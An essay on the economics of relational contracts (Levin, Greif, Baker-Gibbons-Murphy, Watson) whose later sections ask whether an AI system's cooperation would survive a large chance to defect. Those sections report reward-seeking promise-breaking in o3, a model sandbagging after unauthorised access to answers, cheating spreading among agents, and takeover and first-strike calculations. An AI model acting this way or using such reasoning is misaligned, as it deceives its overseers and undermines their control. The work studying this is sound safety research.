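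In Levin's theory, the best contract can stay the same every period because the parties can pay each other any sum immediately. *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) assumes that the parties cannot borrow. If a tempted party could make a large payment at the start as a bond, she would not need to wait for her rewards. She cannot afford that bond, so the contract postpones her rewards instead.

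In their model, two parties invest in joint production and either can seize part of the output. As one party's postponed rewards come closer, she has more to lose, so her partner can safely invest more. At first she may even invest more than is efficient, which in effect compensates her partner with extra effort. After a finite time the terms stop changing, and either both invest efficiently or both invest too little. This pattern fits the Ecuadorian supply relationships that Brugués studied, in which trade began inefficiently low and grew.

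Thomas and Worrall point out that postponement can fail if the tempted party is the less patient one. With a discount factor of 0.8, the grower would value $10 a week at $50 but the postponed rewards at only about $15. She also has to trust the buyer, who will be tempted to leave just as the expensive payments begin. Thomas and Worrall find that when neither side can commit, at most one side can have its rewards postponed.

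### Widening the punishment

Two people who have several agreements with each other can treat a breach of one as the end of all of them. Suppose the grower's rose business with a buyer is worth $90 to her and she could gain $60 by cheating on it, while her carnation business with him is worth $50 and she could gain $70 by cheating. If the agreements were separate, she would cheat on the carnations. If any breach ends both, cheating on both would gain her $130 but lose her $140, so she keeps both agreements.

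*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) applies this analysis to firms that meet in several markets. Pooling works by using spare enforcement power from one market in another. As Neubauer (1999) explains, it adds nothing when the firms and markets are identical. If the agreements on roses and carnations were each worth $90 to the grower, and cheating on each would gain her $100, she would cheat on both at once, gaining $200 and losing $180.

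Selling in two markets can make it easier for firms to sustain collusion if the booms come at different times, even when the markets are alike on average. In the earlier cartel example, with a discount factor of 0.55, each firm could gain 10 by cheating in a boom but would lose only 9.2. If the same two firms also sell in a second market that always slumps when the first one booms, a firm that cheats in both gains 15 but loses 18.3.

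In *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, Spagnolo (1999) questions another assumption, that a firm values every extra dollar of profit equally. Taxes, managers' pay and difficulty in raising money can all make extra profit worth less to a firm that is already doing well. Suppose a firm operates in two identical markets and values each period's total profit at its square root. In each market it earns 8 per period by colluding, or 16 once by cheating and nothing afterwards. If its rivals punish cheating only in the market where it happens, the firm needs a discount factor of about 0.43 to keep colluding. If they respond to cheating in either market by ending collusion in both, it needs only 0.29, because the second windfall is worth less to the firm than the first and losing its last source of profit does the most harm.

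Pooling spreads cheating from one deal to the others when a temptation is too large to resist. If someone offers the grower an extra $200 for her roses, she will take it and cheat on the carnations as well. Partners who could pool their dealings don't always do so. American shippers, for example, punish large trucking companies route by route.

A whole community can also punish a breach. An agent who has business worth $90 with each of ten merchants will resist a temptation of up to $900 if cheating one would lose him the business of all ten. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, formed this kind of coalition. They sent goods to overseas agents they could not watch, and an agent who cheated one trader could expect the others to stop hiring him.

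One of Greif's main examples is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Greif says merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him after someone accused him of embezzling another trader's money. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject the whole theory, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates.

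The dispute over Abun is partly about the meaning of one word. Edwards and Ogilvie say the accusation was made in a court of law, but Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. He also counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in all the secondary sources they cite for their claim. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving documents, which come from a synagogue's storeroom in Fustat, Egypt, cannot show how often traders went to court.

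Abun complained in his letters that nobody would trade with him, which is good evidence that merchants with no part in the quarrel shunned him. A few such cases cannot show that the whole community did this as a rule. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, offers an intermediate reading, in which traders in tight clusters, linked by a few people with contacts in several clusters, spread enough news to support long-distance trade. The case also shows how collective punishment can go wrong, since Abun had little success in rebuilding his business even after he cleared his name.

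*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a study of informal loans in two shantytowns in Lima, in which Karlan and colleagues (2009) treated friendships as collateral. Suppose Ana's friendship with Bea is worth $50 and Bea's with Carla is worth $20. Bea can then vouch for Ana to borrow up to $20 from Carla, because the weaker friendship sets the limit. The borrowing patterns in Lima supported this prediction, and indirect links mattered about as much as direct ones.

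Communities need to know who cheated. In theory, strangers can cooperate without knowing this if cheating would spread through the group and back to whoever began it. Wolitzky argues that this threat is fragile, because a large group may include a few people who always behave badly and would set off the spread. Online markets use ratings to identify cheats, but a trader with a bad rating can rejoin under a new name. One remedy is to give all newcomers poor terms at first, which makes changing names less attractive but also penalizes honest newcomers.

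### When courts help and when they do harm

A court can punish some breaches directly, but it can also soften the consequences of others. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) shows that a good enough formal contract can make every informal agreement impossible, including one that would have worked perfectly without the formal contract.

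Their model has a firm that can pay two kinds of bonus. A formal bonus depends on something a court can verify, such as sales, which reflects the worker's real contribution imperfectly. An informal bonus depends on the contribution itself, which the firm and the worker can see but a court cannot. If the firm refuses to pay an informal bonus it owes, the worker will never trust it again but will still work under a formal contract. The firm therefore pays only if

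informal bonus ≤ (profit with both bonuses − profit with the formal bonus alone) / r,

where r is the interest rate per period. A better formal measure raises the profit the firm could still earn after a breach, and so reduces what it would lose.

The table applies their formulas to a success worth $100 to the firm, using an 8% interest rate and the effort costs and outside wage from their illustration. Distortion is zero if the formal measure responds to effort exactly as the real contribution does.

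| Distortion | Formal bonus | Informal bonus | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal measure | none | $69 | $5.55 |
| 4 | $5 | $73 | $5.85 |
| 3 | $7 | $72 | $5.84 |
| 1 | $46 | $8 | $2.81 |
| 0.5 | $67 | none | $3.56 |
| 0 | $100 | none | $6.33 |

Improving the measure from 3 to 1 cuts the firm's profit by more than half. At 3, a firm that broke its promise could earn only 8 cents a period with a formal contract, so it had a lot to lose. At 1, it could earn $2.17, so the worker would no longer believe a promise of more than $8. A better measure makes up for that lost trust only when it is nearly perfect.

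When distortion is 4, the firm cannot make a profit from a formal contract alone, so a breach would still close the business. The formal bonus makes the relationship slightly more profitable, which lets the firm promise a slightly larger informal bonus. Courts can thus strengthen an informal agreement if they make cooperation more valuable without giving the firm a profitable alternative.

Baker and colleagues support the model with company histories. At Heinz, managers whose bonuses depended on yearly earnings growth changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Lincoln Electric pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation. These cases show why firms want both kinds of bonus, but not how often a better formal contract has destroyed an informal one.

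Courts can also help a community punish cheaters. According to Greif, they made cheating public among the Maghribi traders and helped define what counted as cheating.

### Starting small

People who doubt a new partner can start with small stakes and raise them over time. Suppose a buyer thinks a new supplier has a 5% chance of being honest, and an honest supplier would be worth $100 to him. A trial order on which he could lose $1 has an expected cost of 95 cents and an expected benefit of $5. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that two honest partners can always cooperate by starting small enough, however little they trust each other at first. If partners can commit to a schedule for raising the stakes, dishonest ones reveal themselves quickly. They do so more slowly in Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), where the partners can keep revising the schedule.

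Foreign buyers often test factories in poorer countries with a small order for a simple product. In Rauch and Watson's *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (1999), such an order shows whether a supplier can carry out a large project. It tests ability better than honesty, because an incompetent supplier cannot imitate a competent one, but a dishonest supplier can easily deliver a small order on time.

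Like the enemy in Sobel's model, a dishonest supplier will behave honestly on a trial order if she expects something better later. Suppose she knows that in 20 weeks she will have a chance to steal $10,000. Ignoring her ordinary profits, that chance is worth about $1,200 today at a weekly discount factor of 0.9, so she would steal $1,500 from a trial order if she could, and expose herself. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later chance is worth about $8,200, so the buyer would have to risk nearly as much on the trial as on the order he is worried about.

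The buyer can do better by dividing the large order. If the supplier could never steal more than $500 at a time, waiting to steal would be worth at most about $410 to her, even if she were patient. She would therefore steal a trial order worth slightly more than that, which would expose her.

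## Would an AI system's cooperative record survive a high-value chance to defect?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually do what people ask of them. Some researchers doubt that this record is good evidence of how a far more powerful system would behave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win.

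Today's AI systems could gain little by misbehaving. A chatbot that broke its instructions could hardly keep what it took, and its developer could retrain it or switch it off. A much more capable system might one day be able to seize enough computers, money or weapons that nobody could correct it afterwards. If earlier systems cooperated only because they had little to gain by misbehaving, we could not use their good record to predict what this one would do.

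But a system might also cooperate because training gave it aims close to its developer's, or a dislike of cheating that outweighs any gain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model pursuing a high score and a model pursuing what its developers intended behave identically whenever the scoring rewards the intended behaviour. A model might also seek approval to protect some other aim, as Joe Carlsmith and others had described earlier. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, it could have a spotless record until its overseers could no longer affect what it cared about, when it would have no more reason to please them.

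The gain from defecting may not have to be enormous. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats AI systems as their developers' property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the first system has little future to lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that its owner replaces it. Even if the system is perfectly patient, its effective discount factor is 0.9, and it would break the agreement for anything worth more than nine months of cooperation. Threatening further penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side therefore does best by disabling the other first. The model assumes that the system's goals conflict with people's, that it plans strategically and that it has at least moderate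 power.

### Keeping a promise when honesty pays

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it expects will earn a high score. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training.

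The researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

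| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy that expected a reward for honesty kept 91% of its promises. Someone who saw only that record would have had no warning of what the same model did under the opposite expectation.

Released models also go through safety training, which may weaken this tendency. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training always removes the tendency, because a reward-seeking model can score as well in it as a model that shares its developers' aims. Their experiment changed which behaviour the model expected the grader to reward, but not the size of the reward, so it cannot show how large a temptation an honest model would resist.

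*DecepEval* (2026) compares several conditions that might lead a model to deceive people about its work. In tasks where models used software tools, the chance of a gain produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure from bad consequences produced the least in seven.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test, and wrote the code that the user wanted. In another case, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers chose such cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common this behaviour is.

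A model can also take its grader into account without writing anything about it. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of this in about 5% of the sampled episodes, including episodes where the task never mentioned grading. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even if the model's written reasoning never mentions being tested.

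### Restraint that comes from training

People less worried about a treacherous turn can reply that training may instil habits that do not depend on incentives. A developer can reward honesty in so many situations that a model stays honest without weighing what it could gain by lying, much as some people return a lost wallet without considering keeping it.

The best support for this comes from one model in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never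 cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Even so, 84 clean trials are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, and the only thing an agent could gain by cheating was a passed test. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's honesty in one setting may not carry over to another, even when the stakes are equally low.

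Incentives alone do not explain the other agents' behaviour either, because passing the test was worth the same whether or not a teammate had cheated. The accepted cheat may have seemed like permission, or it may have shown the agents how to cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat also cheated. Incentives still seem to have mattered. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read this and had no earlier work to look at.

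A model's restraint may also be strong but limited, so that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, choose between losing a goal and doing something harmful to save it. They first had it compare goals with each other and harms with each other, to measure how important it rated each goal and how severe it rated each harm. Those ratings explained over half of the variation in its choices on new combinations of goals and harms. The model leaned more towards the harmful act when the goal was more important, and more towards refusing when the harm was worse.

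Jaipersaud and Creager also show how a low rate of harmful acts can mislead. A model with a 5% rate may have reached a decision in every run and refused in 95% of them, or it may have reached a decision in only one run in ten and chosen harm in half of those. When Qwen had to find the conflict by reading through a simulated mailbox, its low rate came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision, so the rate was not a sign of restraint.

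### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games that economists use to study people, all of known length. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

Later models vary widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth. In the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond, it never cooperated. Its written reasoning in the first nine rounds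 often mentioned trust and reputation.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last, when people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro's record over nine rounds predicted its behavior in the tenth very poorly, even though the temptation to defect had not grown.

Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply backward reasoning to these games. Instructions may matter too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points. In one-shot games, the modern models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. When the games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the models gained about 59% of what full cooperation would have added.

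Changing that chance to 70% or 90% made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This is not very surprising, because the theory allows cooperation at all three values. With that game's payoffs, the first threshold for cooperation is 0.5 and the second is about 0.67.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the game had at least a 50% chance of continuing. When they cut the chance to 25%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defecting, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports results closer to the theory, from a game in which players can help each other at a loss to themselves. Most models cooperated more as the stated discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, and reasoning models responded most clearly. In *Interactive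 Benchmarks* (2026), cooperation in a repeated trust game came close to its peak when games lasted about 13 rounds on average, and making them longer had mixed effects.

### Larger payoffs and broken promises

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed the choices of all five models they tested, although in theory it should change nothing. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself at ten scales, from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much:

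| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models' behavior changed most when the payoffs were small fractions. Grok mostly defected at those scales, although it mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Above the original scale, the models showed no common trend. They may have been responding to how the numbers were written, since none of them received anything for its points.

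The stakes usually grow within a single centipede game, in which two players take turns either leaving a growing pot or taking most of it and ending the game. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), the player who ended the game took 75% of the pot. At most of their turns, GPT-5.4 Nano and two other models almost always took the money. Because these models defected so readily, we cannot tell from them whether a cooperative model would keep cooperating as the pot grew.

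Promises do little to constrain models in one-shot games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 57% of cases, mostly without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves. The students in Vanberg's experiment also kept other people's promises less often than their own.

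A broken promise can help the other players rather than betray them. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five copies of the model Llama played a game in which diners split a restaurant bill equally. They broke 98% of their promises by announcing that they would order expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. The GPT agents broke 97% of theirs and all ordered expensive meals, which left everyone worse off. In other games, the same models kept nearly all their promises.

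None of these experiments tested the case of concern, in which the temptation to defect rises sharply in one round while the rest of the game stays the same. They show that some models respond to the end of a relationship and that others cooperate when a selfish player would not, but they provide little evidence of how either kind would respond to a very large gain from defecting.

### Trade and shared law

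Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems more to lose by granting them the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI system might then trade a cancer cure for computing power to pursue its own goals. A single treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not work, because the destroyed side could not sue. Many small trades could instead make future trade valuable enough for both sides to protect.

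They think a right not to be switched off would help much less. People could not credibly promise to respect it as systems grew more capable. The right would also benefit the AI system only at people's expense, whereas trade can leave both better off.

Suppose an AI system earns 60 a year from its own property and another 15 from trade with people, whose property would be worth 40 a year to it. Trying to seize everything would bring it 100 a year if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and trade would end either way. The system should keep the peace as long as its chance of success is below 75%. Without trade, that threshold would drop to 60%. A system that expects its owner to switch it off soon has almost nothing to lose, so even a small chance of success is worth taking.

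Legal rights and trade can therefore deter a system that has a moderate chance of winning. To deter one that is certain to win, trade would have to be worth at least 40 a year to it, as much as everything people own.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI systems become better at everything. Suppose an inspection takes an AI system one hour and a person ten, but the system could earn $1,000 in that hour by doing research. It would gain by paying a person less than $100 an hour to do the inspection. This shows that trade can continue, but not that it is more profitable than seizure. If the land and electricity that support the worker would earn the system $200 an hour, it would gain more by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would leave many routes to conflict open.

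In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that sharing a law that keeps the peace matters more than sharing values. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reposted, he compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect their property. He argues that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, breaking that law would endanger the robots too. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he notes that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live with others who look, talk and act differently.

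However, AI systems might agree on a law that protects only themselves. Human legal systems have often protected one group's property while allowing people to take another's. A commenter on Hanson's post also objected that if developers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that this would be far better for people than obedience to the law alone. We can gain something by trading with the world economy, but we would gain much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please us.

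### Making deals with AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed narrower deals, in which a developer pays a system for admitting that its goals differ from the developer's. Such a deal is cheapest while the system is weak. In the example above, a system with no property and a 1% chance of seizing 100 a year can expect only 1 a year from trying, so a guaranteed 2 a year would be a better offer. Once its chance reached 50%, it would want more than 50. An early deal could therefore fail as the system grew stronger, unless the developer used what the system revealed to correct its goals or limit its power.

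The system would also have to trust the developer, which could take the confession and then retrain the system without paying. A neutral party could hold the payment, but the system would need a way to check that the party existed and would pay.

Experiments suggest that enforcement matters for AI agents too. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which GPT-4o agents sold goods whose quality buyers could check only after paying. Sellers misstated quality when only buyers' ratings restrained them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false.

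In Tewolde and colleagues' games, contracts with automatic payments recovered 80% of the possible gains from cooperation, more than repetition did. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found that agents broke contracts written in ordinary language when it suited them. It recommends giving agents real institutional incentives to keep their contracts. Deposits and contracts like these need an enforcer that the agents cannot overpower.

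### Copies, successors and unknown patience

AI systems differ from firms and people in ways that affect most of these arguments. If a company employs 1,000 people who each have an independent 1% chance of betraying it, about ten will, and the rest can stop them. If it runs 1,000 copies of one AI system that all reason alike, there may be a 1% chance that they all betray it at once. Copies with a common goal may also have no reason to fear each other, in which case they would not need the shared law that Hanson hopes would protect people.

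Misbehaviour can spread among copies even if they haven't planned it. Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

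An AI system's record also applies only to the version that produced it. Affonso found that among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A customer who upgraded could therefore lose a cooperative partner without noticing.

Nobody knows how patient an AI system would be. A system that cared only about its current task would have a discount factor near zero, and no future relationship could restrain it. If it cared equally about every future year, it would be an excellent trading partner, unless it had a good enough chance of escaping punishment, in which case patience would make it more dangerous. The experiments that state a discount factor measure how well a model follows the rules of a game, which is weak evidence of how it would value its own future.

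Unlike a rose buyer, developers can change a system's dispositions before relying on it, expose it to the same temptation thousands of times, and study its internal activity while it decides. But they cannot safely give it a real chance to escape their control, so they have to use imitations, which a capable system may recognise as tests.
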